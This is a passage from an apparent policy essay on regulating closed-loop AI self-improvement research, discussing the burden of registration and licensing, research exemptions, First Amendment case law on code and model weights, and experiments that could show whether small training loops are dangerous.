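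The burden would depend heavily on the procedure. Chen and colleagues' survey of self-improvement research includes roughly 940 papers from 2026. If each represented one project and registration took four hours, the field would spend about 3,800 hours a year on it, or two people's working time. If each project needed a licence and an official spent 20 hours on each application, the regulator would need about ten full-time staff. These totals are probably too high, since many of the papers don't involve closed loops. Delay would be a bigger burden. A 60-day wait is 22 times as long as the researcher's 65-hour loop, and a better open-weight model might come out in the meantime.

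The exemption also has to define research. New York's RAISE Act exempts accredited universities, which is easy to check but leaves out independent researchers. A company could also fund a university laboratory to run its loops. US export controls instead exempt research that scientists intend to publish and share broadly. That test suits independent researchers, but it would be risky here if "publish" included the weights, because the exemption would encourage people to release the models that worry the regulator. A better condition would require researchers to publish their method and results but keep the weights private, although this would make the work harder for other scientists to reproduce.

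A regulator could also encourage researchers to register by offering registered projects free computing time. The logs would then be on a machine that the regulator can inspect. SB 1047 would have created CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups, and the June 2024 version gave academics and the open-source community one seat each on the supervising board.

### Code, weights and free speech

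Some researchers would object that limits on training loops restrict speech. American courts have partly accepted this argument for software. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs. The order targeted the program's function rather than its expression. Courts generally uphold such a restriction if it serves a substantial government interest and does not burden much more speech than necessary.

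By this reasoning, a ban on operating a closed loop is fairly safe from legal challenge, because a researcher could still write the code for the loop, publish it and describe how it works. A ban on *developing* self-improvement technology, as the press describes McNerney's proposed pause, would be easier to challenge if it covered someone who writes the code and never runs it. Weights are a harder case than code because people can't read them the way they read a program, and a court might see them as closer to a machine than to a text.

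A licence raises a further problem because the government must give permission in advance. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, needed an export licence to publish an encryption program online. A panel of federal judges ruled for Bernstein in 1999, partly because officials had almost unlimited discretion and the procedure lacked adequate safeguards. The court withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, but never issued a new one because the government relaxed its rules. The 1999 ruling is therefore not binding, but it suggests that a licence for training loops should have clear criteria, a deadline and a quick appeal. The part of the licensing clause most open to legal challenge would be the condition that registered researchers may not publish their models, since it directly restricts publication.

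Reporting duties can raise free-speech objections too. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court sided with X Corp. against a California law that required social media companies to explain how they define hate speech and disinformation. The court thought this probably forced them to express opinions on controversial subjects. Requiring researchers to report how much compute a loop used is much less open to challenge than requiring them to explain why their work might endanger humanity, because the amount of compute is a fact.

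### What each side would have to show

Supporters of a general ban would have to show that a small loop can produce something dangerous, and an experiment could test part of this. Researchers could run the same closed loop with budgets of 10²¹, 10²² and 10²³ FLOP, and measure after each cycle how well the new model does AI research on tasks not used in the loop. If the gains shrink to nothing at every budget, small loops are probably harmless for now. If they keep growing at 10²², a floor of 10²³ is too high. Researchers would have to repeat the experiment with each new generation of open-weight models. Supporters also need evidence that a ban would change what people do, since a lone operator has little chance of being caught.

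Supporters of rules that bind only large developers have to show that work on autonomous AI training stays at companies regulators can monitor. A regulator could track how many researchers leave covered companies for start-ups that build on downloaded models, and how much computing power those start-ups rent. A sharp rise in these numbers after the law took effect would weaken the case for such rules, particularly if the start-ups sold their models back to the large companies.

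Critics who expect serious harm to research would have to measure it. They could use the method from the study of anthrax and Ebola papers to compare papers per dollar, delays and departures before and after a law, with a similar field as a control. This works only if someone collects the figures before the law takes effect. An unsure legislature could start with the activity trigger for two years, which would provide those figures and a count of closed loops without making any of them illegal. However, operators who fear a later ban would have a reason not to register.
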